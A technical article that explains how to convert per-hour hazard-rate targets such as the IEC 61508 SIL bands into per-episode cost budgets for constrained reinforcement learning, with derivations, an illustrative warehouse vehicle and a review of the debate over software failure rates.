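# Converting per-hour hazard rates into per-episode cost budgets in reinforcement learning

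## Hazard rates, episodes and cost budgets

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control systems whose failure can hurt people. For a machine in constant use, functional safety requirements usually limit the rate of dangerous events, for example to one per million hours of operation. Constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a controller by trial and error while limiting some measure of harm. These methods set a budget for each run of the task, such as a total cost of at most 25. The budget has no unit of time, so a cost of 25 could come from a run of a minute or a day, and from one long event or twenty-five short ones. To convert a rate into a budget, an engineer must find out from elsewhere how long a run lasts and how much cost each event adds. Although the algebra is easy, most conversions go wrong at this step.

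### Where hourly targets come from

The hazard rate, written $\lambda$, is the expected number of dangerous events per hour of operation, given that none has yet occurred. The condition matters for anything that ages, because the hazard rate describes the next hour, and a worn brake that has survived 5,000 hours may be much more likely to fail in that hour than a new one. In *Calculation of PFH*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish this conditional rate from the frequency of failures regardless of what happened earlier. If the rate is constant, failures form a Poisson process (events that arrive independently at a steady average pace) and both quantities equal $\lambda$, though Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the two concepts still differ.

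One widely used set of hourly targets comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard attaches a safety integrity level, or SIL, to each safety function, meaning a specific protective task such as stopping a vehicle when someone steps in front of it. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the bands for functions that work continuously or that have to act often:

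| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | In other words, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to below $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to below $10^{-6}$ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to below $10^{-7}$ | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to below $10^{-8}$ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The lower limit in the last row means that, under the standard, nobody may claim a reliability better than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. It does not require a SIL 4 function to fail that often.

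Other industries have similar figures. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives $10^{-7}$ failures per flight hour for an aircraft, with each key component below $10^{-9}$, and $10^{-8}$ per driving hour for road vehicles. For functions that seldom have to act, IEC 61508 sets a target per demand instead. Rausand and Lundteigen put the dividing line at about one demand a year, so a machine that meets people several times an hour is far above it and needs an hourly target. The main body of IEC 62061, a standard specific to machinery, covers control systems in high or continuous demand.

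The bands above come from the 2010 edition, which is still in force. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, still has a table of targets for the same modes of operation. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the third edition's planned publication date.

Engineers abbreviate the hourly measure as PFH, which once stood for "probability of dangerous failure per hour". The 2010 edition dropped that phrase but kept the abbreviation, which now means an average frequency. A machine that fails three times an hour has a frequency of 3 per hour, which can't be a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. A probability also needs a stated period, since at least one failure is more likely in a week than in an hour. At $10^{-6}$ per hour, the two numbers are almost equal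 over a single hour, so the old name caused little error there, but they diverge over long periods. Dividing the probability of at least one failure by an ever longer period gives a result that approaches zero however often the machine fails, because the probability can't rise above 1. Rausand and Lundteigen call this result unrealistic.

The standard also defines the measure as an average over a given period, so a target of $10^{-6}$ per hour permits some hours to be riskier than others. This is an average of one event per million hours, which is about 114 years for one machine that never stops, or a little over a year for a fleet of a hundred. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* objects to the term "frequency" for SIL 4 because a frequency relates to events that actually happen, and few systems run for anywhere near the number of hours involved.

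The meaning of "dangerous failure" affects the design of a cost signal. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a broad reading, which covers any failure that ends the system's ability to perform its safety function, and a narrow reading, which covers only failures that lead to a hazardous event in the equipment under control. If a vehicle's laser scanner breaks and the vehicle detects the fault and halts, that is a dangerous failure only on the broad reading. A simulator that scores a driving policy normally records what happened to the vehicle and the people around it, which is closer to the narrow reading. If the hourly figure on the requirement sheet includes detected faults, it covers events that such a simulator never produces, so the engineer should check which reading the figure uses before converting it.

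### The constrained Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, such as position, speed and sensor readings. Its policy, the rule that training adjusts, selects an action, such as braking or steering left. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property), and returns a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The time between decisions is the control step $\Delta t$, and the control frequency is $1/\Delta t$. An episode is one run of the task, from its start to its end or cut-off. An episode of $T$ hours contains $N = T/\Delta t$ steps, with $\Delta t$ also in hours.

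The goal of training is to find a policy $\pi$ that earns a high total reward on average. Many formulations weight later rewards less by multiplying a reward received $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1.

The constrained version, which the literature credits to Altman's 1999 book, adds a second number at every step. This is the cost signal $c_t$, which marks unsafe behaviour, and it comes with a cost budget $d$, the upper limit on the expected total cost of an episode. In symbols,

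$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy $\pi$ might produce. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the discounting and gives every step the same weight.

An hourly safety requirement can plausibly be expressed as a cost budget, because a budget is itself a statement about safety. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can check before training which penalty size corresponds to which safety specification. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a one may produce an agent that learns nothing.

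Papers that share the symbol $d$ define the constraint differently. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) uses a discounted sum over an endless run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses episodes of fixed length and discounts cost and reward by separate factors. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark paper, requires the limit to hold from every starting state, whereas the two surveys average over starting states. Ray and colleagues do not discount. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) evaluate policies on undiscounted totals, but the implementations they study learn from discounted ones. A budget copied from one of these settings to another can therefore change meaning without anyone noticing.

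The budget of 25 is not tied to any length of real time. Ray and colleagues used it for every constrained algorithm in Safety Gym, their suite of simulated robot tasks. Episodes there last 1,000 steps and the cost is 1 at each step with an unsafe interaction, so the limit amounts to 0.025 per step. Tetteh and Fleming use the same limit and episode length in all their tasks, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also has a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting for a human to choose, and they built the suite to compare algorithms, so 25 should not be read as a safety target. An agent that uses its whole budget is in violation for 2.5% of its steps, which is 90 seconds in every hour of operation, whatever the length of a step. If each violation lasted 2 seconds, there would be 45 violations an hour, which is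 45 million times the rate allowed by a requirement of $10^{-6}$ per hour.

The constraint limits an average over episodes and leaves any single episode free to exceed $d$. Tetteh and Fleming give a small worked case: a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean of 10, comfortably within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten overshoots that budget fourfold. They found the same pattern in trained agents. On a navigation task with hazardous areas to avoid, policies trained with an algorithm named Constrained Policy Optimization had a mean cost of 19, within budget, while the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. (They were also poor at the task, with a return of 2.9 where three other algorithms reached about 25 and broke the budget.)

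An hourly hazard target is an average, as is a cost budget, so the budget's lack of a limit on individual episodes is a smaller problem for conversion than it appears. A target of one dangerous event per million hours places no limit on any particular hour, just as a mean cost of 25 places none on any particular episode. However, the two averages may measure different things. A cost of 100 could come from a hundred separate near-collisions or one long one, which a rate would count as 100 events or as one.

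Researchers have formulated other constraints. Wachi and colleagues include a limit on the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state, and limits that must hold in every episode. Kushwaha and colleagues add limits on risk measures such as the average cost of the worst episodes. The probability limit most closely resembles a safety requirement. It would cap $\delta$, the probability that an episode contains at least one violation. But Wachi and colleagues report that it is hard to solve directly, and that most work on it uses approximations or extra assumptions. Well-known algorithms such as Constrained Policy Optimization limit expected total cost, so in practice the hourly target has to be converted into a $d$.

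### What the conversion needs

A rate in events per hour and a budget in cost per episode are both silent on the following:

- The length of an episode, $T$. Without it there is no way from "per hour" to "per episode".
- The length of a control step, $\Delta t$, which fixes how many times per hour the environment can charge a cost.
- What the cost counts. It may be 1 at every step of a violation, or 1 only once however long the violation goes on. If every step counts, the engineer also needs the dwell time $\tau$, which is how long a single violation lasts.
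- The discounting. With $\gamma$ below 1, a violation late in the episode uses up less of the budget than the same violation early on.
- The exposure $f$, the fraction of operating time in which a violation is possible at all. A simulator full of people and a warehouse that is mostly empty can give very different hourly rates for the same policy.

### An illustrative vehicle

An invented example shows how large each correction is. A driverless vehicle carries pallets around a warehouse where people also work. A violation occurs when the vehicle comes closer to a person than the required separation distance. A hazardous situation is a condition in which a violation could happen, which here means that a person is nearby. The vehicle can pass through thousands of hazardous situations without a violation. An encounter is one continuous stay in a hazardous situation.

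| Quantity (illustrative vehicle) | Value | Follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Target hazard rate, $\lambda$ | $10^{-6}$ per hour | one violation in a million hours |
| Episode length, $T$ | 6 minutes | 0.1 hours, so 10 episodes per hour |
| Control frequency, $1/\Delta t$ | 20 Hz | $\Delta t$ = 0.05 s, so 7,200 steps per episode |
| Dwell time, $\tau$ | 2 s | 40 steps per violation |
| Encounters | 12 per hour, 10 s each | 120 s per hour, so $f = 1/30$ |

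The target rate of $10^{-6}$ is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. It belongs to SIL 1, and anything lower belongs to SIL 2. The table leaves out the discount factor and what the cost counts because these are choices made when setting up the training, not facts about the vehicle.

An average episode for this vehicle has 1.2 encounters, which take up 240 of its 7,200 steps. No violation is possible in the other 6,960 steps because nobody is near enough. The target allows one violation per million hours of operation, which is ten million such episodes.

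## From a constant hourly rate to the probability of a violation in one episode

If the hazard rate $\lambda$ is constant, an episode of $T$ hours contains at least one violation with probability $\delta = 1-e^{-\lambda T}$. At the rates in the SIL table, this is almost exactly $\lambda T$, so an engineer can usually just multiply the rate by the episode length. The assumption of a constant rate is disputable for a trained policy, and safety engineers have argued for decades about whether it holds for ordinary software.

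### The derivation

Let $S(t)$ be the probability that the vehicle has run for $t$ hours without a violation. Every episode starts clean, so $S(0)=1$. To reach time $t+dt$ without a violation, the vehicle must first reach $t$, which has probability $S(t)$, and then get through the short interval $dt$. By the definition of the hazard rate, the probability of a violation in that interval, given none so far, is $\lambda\,dt$. Therefore

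$$S(t+dt) = S(t)\,(1-\lambda\,dt), \qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = -\lambda S .$$

A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size decays exponentially, so $S(T)=e^{-\lambda T}$. The probability of at least one violation is whatever remains:

$$\delta = 1-e^{-\lambda T}, \qquad\text{and in the other direction}\qquad \lambda = -\frac{\ln(1-\delta)}{T} .$$

The illustrative vehicle has a target of $10^{-6}$ per hour and episodes of 0.1 hours, so $\lambda T = 10^{-7}$ and $\delta$ is also $10^{-7}$, or one episode in ten million. $T$ has to be in hours; entering 6, for six minutes, makes $\delta$ 60 times too large. If the rate varies within an episode, its integral over the episode replaces $\lambda T$ in the formula.

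### When multiplying is good enough

The formula is the area under the curve $e^{-u}$ between $u=0$ and $u=\lambda T$. Over that range the curve lies below 1 and above the straight line $1-u$, and the areas under those two lines give the bounds

$$\lambda T - \frac{(\lambda T)^2}{2} \;\le\; \delta \;\le\; \lambda T .$$

The product $\lambda T$ is therefore never less than the probability, and exceeds it by at most a fraction $\lambda T/2$ of the product. When $\lambda T$ is small, the error is very close to that limit.

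| $\lambda T$ | Running time at $10^{-6}$ per hour | $\delta$ | $\delta$ falls short of $\lambda T$ by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 6 minutes | $10^{-7}$ | 0.000005% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 hours (about 14 months) | 0.00995 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 100,000 hours (about 11 years) | 0.0952 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 1 million hours (about 114 years) | 0.632 | 37% |

The error in approximating $\delta$ by $\lambda T$ is negligible for the episode lengths a simulator is likely to run and the rates a safety standard is likely to allow. An engineer who predicts the probability from a known rate errs on the safe side, because the prediction is slightly high. Using $\lambda T$ as the limit on $\delta$ errs on the unsafe side, because a policy that just meets this limit has a rate slightly above the target. Dividing a measured $\delta$ by $T$ is also unsafe, because it gives too low a rate. The definition of the hourly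 measure that *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* reproduces offers this division as an approximation in some cases, and it works well for rare failures. Violations are not rare early in training, however. Suppose the illustrative vehicle, with a half-trained policy, commits a violation in 95% of its six-minute episodes. Division gives 9.5 violations an hour, while the inverse formula gives 30. An engineer who plots the hourly rate over the course of training should use the logarithm, because division understates the early rates, here by a factor of about three.

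When $\lambda T$ is very small, rounding can make the computed probability inaccurate. In single-precision arithmetic, which is common in machine learning, the numbers just below 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart. A program that computes $1-e^{-\lambda T}$ directly therefore returns $1.19\times10^{-7}$ for $\lambda T=10^{-7}$, which is 19% too high, and zero for $\lambda T=10^{-8}$. Most numerical libraries provide `expm1` and `log1p`, which avoid this problem.

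The product $\lambda T$ also has a meaning of its own, as the expected number of violations in the episode. If the vehicle carries on after each violation at the same rate, the number of violations $N$ follows the Poisson distribution, which Rausand and Lundteigen give as

$$\Pr(N=n) = \frac{(\lambda T)^n}{n!}\,e^{-\lambda T} .$$

At $\lambda T = 1$, about 37% of episodes have no violation, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more. The average is one violation per episode, although only 63% of episodes have any. The difference, 0.368, is the expected number of repeat violations per episode, meaning those after the first. For the illustrative vehicle at its target rate, this number is about $5\times10^{-15}$, so limiting the expected number of violations is practically equivalent to limiting the probability of any violation. The two limits are no longer equivalent if one violation makes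 another more likely, for instance if the vehicle enters a person's space, backs off and immediately re-enters it. The expected count then exceeds $\lambda T$, but $\delta$ does not change because it depends only on the first violation.

### Putting episodes back together

With a constant rate, the probability of a violation over a given total time doesn't depend on how that time is divided into episodes, because survival probabilities multiply and the product of $n$ factors of $e^{-\lambda T}$ is $e^{-\lambda nT}$. For example, a million six-minute episodes of the illustrative vehicle add up to 100,000 hours. The probability of completing all of them without a violation is $(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.905, so the probability of at least one violation is 0.095. A single run of 100,000 hours has $\lambda T=0.1$, and the table above gives the same 0.095.

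Parts that age do not behave this way. Rausand and Lundteigen include the Weibull distribution, a common model for the lifetime of such parts. Its average rate over a period $\tau$ from new is $\lambda^{\alpha}\tau^{\alpha-1}$, where their $\tau$ is the length of the period, not the dwell time. With $\alpha=1$ this is $\lambda$. With $\alpha=2$ the average rate doubles whenever the period doubles, so a million short runs, each with a new part, would be very weak evidence about one long run with a single part.

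Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that short runs of software don't add up to a long one, even though software doesn't age. In their view, a million copies that each run for an hour without failing give no confidence that one copy will run for two hours. One of their examples is a program that works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next execution, when its 16-bit counter wraps round to zero.

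The same objection applies to episodes. Suppose the control software of the illustrative vehicle had such a counter, that it advanced by one at every control step, and that the vehicle failed to brake when it wrapped. At 20 steps a second, this would happen about 55 minutes after switching on. A six-minute episode has only 7,200 steps, so if the simulator restarts the software for each episode, a million episodes would produce no failures from this cause. A vehicle on an eight-hour shift would fail within the first hour. The formula assumes a constant rate, so this example doesn't show that it is wrong, but the simulator's results would not reveal that the rate varies. The remedy is either to restart the real software as often as the simulated one or to run some simulated episodes as long as a shift.

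### How a policy that never wears out can have a failure rate

It isn't obvious what "failures per hour" could mean for a trained policy, because a policy doesn't wear out as hardware does. Its parameters stay fixed once training has stopped, and unless it picks its actions partly at random, as some policies do, the same input always produces the same action. If a deterministic policy brakes too late in some exact situation, it will brake too late every time that situation recurs.

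The usual answer is that the randomness lies in what the policy meets. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* makes the point for software in general: a program that fails on a certain input always fails on it, but the process that presents the inputs may well be random, and then so are the times of the failures. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, turns this into a definition for a trained model, using a neural network that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Write $f(x)$ for the model's response to input $x$, and let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ be 1 if that response is incorrect and 0 if it is correct. Then

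$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x) .$$

This is the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong. Training fixes the first factor, so all the randomness comes from the second, which depends on where the model is deployed.

Suppose the illustrative vehicle's policy handles every encounter correctly except those in which a person steps backwards out of a gap between two racks, where it always brakes too late. The vehicle has 12 encounters an hour. If one encounter in 12 million is of this kind, the policy has a hazard rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour and just meets its target. In a second warehouse with narrower aisles, such encounters might be ten times as common. The same policy would then have a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour and miss the target. A policy's failure rate therefore applies only to a particular set of conditions. It also applies only to one frozen version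 of the policy, since each training update produces a different policy with different mistakes.

For the rate to be constant as well, the bad encounters must occur at a steady average pace and independently of one another. Pai discusses how both conditions can fail. The mix of inputs may drift over the years, so he ties the failure probability to a period for which the mix should stay stable. Successive camera images also resemble each other, so the network's mistakes on them are not independent. Pai still assumes independence when calculating how accurate the network must be, but insists that the finished network later be checked on realistic image sequences.

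That check matters because errors can cluster. A detector that misses one image in ten does little harm if the misses are scattered and it gets a dozen looks at each sign. But if it misses every image of one sign in ten, its error rate per image is the same and extra looks don't help. Errors at control steps 0.05 seconds apart can cluster in the same way. Successive encounters are on average five minutes apart and usually involve different people, so they are much more likely to be independent. This makes the constant-rate assumption more believable per encounter or per hour than per step.

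### Why aviation has not given software a failure rate

Civil aviation has firm numerical limits for the aircraft as a whole. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives one explanation of the best-known limit. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and no such condition is to occur in the life of the fleet, then each condition can have a rate of at most about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour.

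Software, however, is not assigned a numerical failure rate. The DO-178B guidelines instead list 66 objectives for documenting, reviewing and testing a program. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet all 66, and the next level down has to meet 65, even though the tolerable rate of failure differs by a factor of 100 between the two levels. Rushby calls it a conundrum that more evidence of correctness should stand in for a lower rate of failure. The successor, DO-178C, warns that development to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted by Daniels and Tudor). According to Pai, the omission is deliberate. A software fault is a design mistake present from the start, so the guidelines focus on finding and correcting such mistakes, with more rigour where the consequences are worse.

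Daniels and Tudor defend this position and think other standards should share it, though IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software. They object mainly to the assumption that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. Besides the counter, they describe a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. In an earlier mailing-list exchange, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor (2015) argued more bluntly that software either works in its context of use or doesn't, and that an unpredictable world does not make its execution random. In the 2022 paper, Daniels and Tudor recommend formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically, instead of statistics. Tudor's company sells a tool for this, and they report a trial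 in which it did well.

Two replies appeared in the same journal. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) agrees that the counter program has no constant chance of failure, but says nobody should have modelled it as if it did. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure in each. To use one, Ladkin says, the analyst has to define a trial, start each trial from a known state, prevent earlier trials from influencing later ones, and keep the operating conditions fixed. He compares the problem to asking how likely a healthy man of 60 is to die while taking two steps forward. The answer depends on whether the man is on his lawn or on the parapet of a 50-storey building.

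Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook sampling mistake, because the date is an input and the test never covered all its values. They concede that a constant probability of failure is not always appropriate, but think it plausible for a reactor protection system, where a year may pass between demands. The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a probability of failure no worse than one in a thousand demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. They also point out that Daniels and Tudor make a statistical argument themselves when they cite nearly 30 years of safe flying as evidence that the aviation guidelines work.

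Both sides accept that testing before entry into service cannot demonstrate a rate like $10^{-9}$ per hour, and both cite Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which found that the classical methods would need impractical amounts of testing. But turning an hourly target into an episode limit requires only that a rate exist, not that anyone can measure it. On whether a rate exists, the replies seem more convincing, because every counterexample that Daniels and Tudor offer breaks a condition that a careful analyst could state and often check. Their case still serves as a warning that these conditions are easy to break without noticing. Reinforcement learning satisfies most of Ladkin's list inside the simulator, where each episode starts from a reset state and ends with a yes or a no, but a warehouse has no such reset.

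Engineers have traditionally left software failure probabilities out of safety analyses because they can aim to make a conventional program correct on every input. This reason is weaker for learned components. Pai notes that a trained model will often respond incorrectly to some inputs it did not see in training, and he proposes putting its failure probability into the same fault tree as the hardware failures, which he acknowledges is a departure from normal practice. He expects aviation to require numerical safety objectives for such components, though his paper predates any settled guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since opened the subject to consultation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a first proposal on trustworthy AI, with a second planned for 2026. According to an agency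 statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems. This would make a failure rate easier to define, because a model that keeps learning in service has no fixed set of mistakes.

### Sites with different rates

Conditions differ between sites even when each site is steady. Suppose the illustrative vehicle works in many warehouses. In half of them the bad kind of encounter never occurs and the hazard rate is 0, and in the other half the rate is $2\lambda$. The average is still $\lambda$, so the fleet as a whole meets its target. But the probability of at least one violation at a randomly chosen site is now

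$$\delta_{\text{mixed}} = \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\left(1-e^{-2\lambda T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the length of the run at that site.

| $\lambda T$ | Same rate everywhere | Half the sites at 0, half at $2\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.00990 |
| 0.1 | 0.0952 | 0.0906 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.499 |

For a six-minute episode the two columns differ by only about $5\times10^{-15}$, so an engineer can use the average rate. Over long runs the mixed-fleet probability is much lower and can never exceed 0.5, because half the sites will never have a violation however long the vehicle runs there. The expected number of violations is the same in both columns, but in the mixed fleet they are concentrated at fewer sites. Any variation in rates between sites has this effect, so a formula that uses the average rate overstates the probability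 of at least one violation at a site.

The probability of a violation also depends on how the simulator picks its warehouses. If it draws a new warehouse for each episode, the differences between warehouses average out, and the probability of at least one violation in ten million episodes (a million hours at the target rate) is 0.632, the same as for a single constant rate. With the same policy and the same mix of warehouses, a real vehicle that spends those million hours in one warehouse, drawn at random at the start, has a probability of 0.432.

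A mixed fleet can also appear to get safer over time. After a million hours at each site, most of the dangerous sites have had a violation, so only 12% of the sites with a clean record are dangerous. The average hazard rate among the clean sites has fallen to about a quarter of $\lambda$, even though no individual site has become safer.

The same arithmetic can account for doubt about the software. To resolve his conundrum, Rushby takes up the idea that assurance work raises the probability that a program is perfect, meaning it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. If the chance of imperfection is $q$, and an imperfect program would fail at a rate $\mu$, the probability of a failure within $T$ hours is $q(1-e^{-\mu T})$, which never exceeds $q$. A small $q$ may be defensible for a hand-written program of modest size, but it is hard to argue for a $q$ much below 1 for a trained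 policy. With $q$ near 1, the formula is close to the single-rate expression $1-e^{-\mu T}$.

The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Someone who works in one of the dangerous warehouses faces a rate of $2\lambda$, twice the target, even if the fleet meets the target on average. If the requirement is meant to protect each person, the $\lambda$ in the formula should be the rate at the worst site where the vehicle will operate.

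## Counting violating steps versus asking whether any violation occurred

The illustrative vehicle's target allows a probability of $\delta = 10^{-7}$ that any violation occurs in an episode. Most constrained algorithms instead limit the expected number of steps at which a violation is in progress. The ratio of that expected number to the probability depends on how violating steps bunch together. It is 40 for this vehicle, but it can be very different for a policy with a different pattern of violations.

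### From a count to a probability

Let $K$ be the number of violating steps in an episode. Episodes without a violation add nothing to the average of $K$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[K] = \Pr(K\ge 1)\cdot \mathbb{E}[K \mid K\ge 1].$$

The first factor on the right is $\delta$. The second is the average number of violating steps in those episodes that have any, and it can't be less than 1. Therefore

$$\Pr(K\ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[K].$$

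Wachi and colleagues prove the same bound with Boole's inequality, under which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. They call a limit on the count a conservative approximation of a limit on the probability. If the two limits are equal, every policy that satisfies the count limit also satisfies the probability limit, but a policy that satisfies the probability limit may exceed the count limit.

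A 2-second violation by the illustrative vehicle lasts 40 steps, so $\delta = 10^{-7}$ corresponds to an expected count of $4\times10^{-6}$ violating steps. An engineer who doesn't know the dwell time can set the count budget to $10^{-7}$, and any policy within that budget is certain to meet the target. But if violations last 2 seconds, this budget is 40 times too strict, because the vehicle would have to go 40 million hours between violations instead of the required one million.

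The looser budget of $4\times10^{-6}$ has the opposite weakness, because it is correct only as long as violations last 40 steps. Training can lower the count by making violations rarer or by making them shorter. If the vehicle learned to back away within two steps, a budget of $4\times10^{-6}$ would allow $\delta = 2\times10^{-6}$, which is 20 times the target. An engineer who uses this budget therefore has to measure the dwell time again on the finished policy. (The figure of 40 also depends on the length of a control step, which the next section takes up.)

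When cost counts violating steps, two policies can have the same mean cost even if one violates the requirement in far more episodes. In a hypothetical example, policy A violates the requirement for a single step in every episode, while policy B does so for 100 consecutive steps in only one episode out of 100. Both have a mean cost of 1, but $\delta$ is 1 for policy A and 0.01 for policy B. With six-minute episodes, policy A has ten violations an hour and policy B has one every ten hours. Policy B is therefore a hundred times better if the hourly target counts violations rather than violating steps.

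Many constrained algorithms multiply the cost by a penalty weight and raise the weight when the mean cost exceeds the budget. This training does not correct for how costs are spread over episodes. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, two policies with the same mean cost exceed the budget by the same amount, even if one spreads its costs over many more episodes than the other.

### How unevenly costs fall in practice

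In Tetteh and Fleming's example from the first section, the mean cost of 10, against a budget of 25, is the product of $\delta = 0.1$ and 100 violating steps per bad episode. If the vehicle had the same $\delta$ in its six-minute episodes, it would have about one bad episode an hour while using less than half its budget.

Their measurements on trained policies suggest that such uneven costs are common. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst 10%, a measure known as conditional value at risk. Across five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks, this average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

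In another navigation task, where a robot has to push a box, one algorithm had a mean cost of 20 per episode and an average of 204 over the worst tenth of episodes. When costs are never negative, the worst-tenth average can be at most ten times the mean, a limit reached only when all the other episodes have zero cost. The published ratio of 10.2 must come from rounding. Nearly all the cost therefore fell in a tenth of the episodes. The robot also failed at the task, with a return of about zero.

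Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on navigation among many hazards. The first optimised reward only in states from which the policy seemed able to stay safe, and the second gave the policy its remaining budget as an input. The third set the penalty weight from the worst recent episodes, and the fourth predicted the whole distribution of future costs. All four failed: as the penalty grew, the return dropped towards zero, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. One explanation they offer is that the hazards lie where the robot needs to go, so no penalty can single out the dangerous behaviour.

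Results were better in tasks where a simulated animal or robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. The paper's own algorithm kept the worst tenth within budget on every training run in three of these four tasks, but in none of the four navigation tasks. Training one standard algorithm with a lower budget of 10 or 5 also kept its worst tenth below 25 on both running tasks tested, though with only one training run per setting. An overly strict count budget may therefore be acceptable where safe episodes are also productive, but in the navigation tasks it would probably stop the robot from doing its job.

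How often an episode goes wrong and how badly it goes wrong can also move in different directions. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in one navigation task, again with one training run per setting:

| Hazards | Episodes with cost of 25 or less | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 63% | 397 |

The setting with two hazards had the largest share of episodes within budget, but its worst episodes had higher costs than the worst episodes with four hazards. More episodes stayed within budget with sixteen hazards than with eight, but the worst tenth had more than twice the cost.

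Replacing the mean with this tail measure would still be a mistake when the target is an hourly rate. A policy with 20 violating steps in every episode has a worst-tenth average of 20, which is within the budget of 25 even though $\delta = 1$. The tail measure describes the cost of the bad episodes, whereas the hourly target concerns the number of violations.

### Three cost signals

Matching the target more closely requires a different cost signal. Let $v_t$ be 1 if a violation is in progress at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, with $v_{-1}=0$. The table compares three signals, and its third column gives each signal's total cost for a hypothetical episode in which the example vehicle enters a person's space for 2 seconds, backs off for 1 second and re-enters for another 2 seconds.

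| Cost signal | Cost at step $t$ | Total in the invented episode | Expected total at the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every violating step | $v_t$ | 80 | $4\times10^{-6}$ |
| Each new violation | $v_t\,(1-v_{t-1})$ | 2 | $10^{-7}$ |
| Latched cost | $v_t\prod_{u<t}(1-v_u)$ | 1 | $10^{-7}$ |

The latched cost is 1 at the first violating step of an episode and 0 at every other step, so an episode's total is either 0 or 1. The expected value of such a total is the probability that it equals 1, which means that

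$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c_t^{\text{latched}}\right] = \delta$$

exactly, for any policy and any dwell time. An engineer can set the budget to $\delta$ and never has to ask how long a violation lasts. The equality requires an undiscounted sum.

If each new violation adds a cost of 1, the expected total cost equals the expected number of violations, so this cost suits a target defined as an average frequency of events. If violations are independent, it is practically equivalent to the latched cost at the target rate.

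However, this signal needs a rule for when one violation ends and the next begins. If sensor noise makes the measured distance flicker across the limit at every step for 2 seconds, the simulator records 20 violations where a safety assessor would record one. Requiring the distance to stay above the limit for one second before a new violation can start solves this, but the state then has to include a timer. The signal also creates an odd incentive for the vehicle to remain inside a person's space once it has entered, because staying adds no further cost, whereas leaving risks re-entering and incurring another.

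### Why latching needs a memory flag

Suppose the vehicle is halfway through an episode and about to meet someone in an aisle. A violation in that encounter has a latched cost of 1 if it is the first in the episode and 0 otherwise. The vehicle's position, speed and sensor readings may be identical in both cases. The cost therefore depends on the past as well as on the current state and action. This breaks the Markov property, which training algorithms rely on when they predict future cost from the current state.

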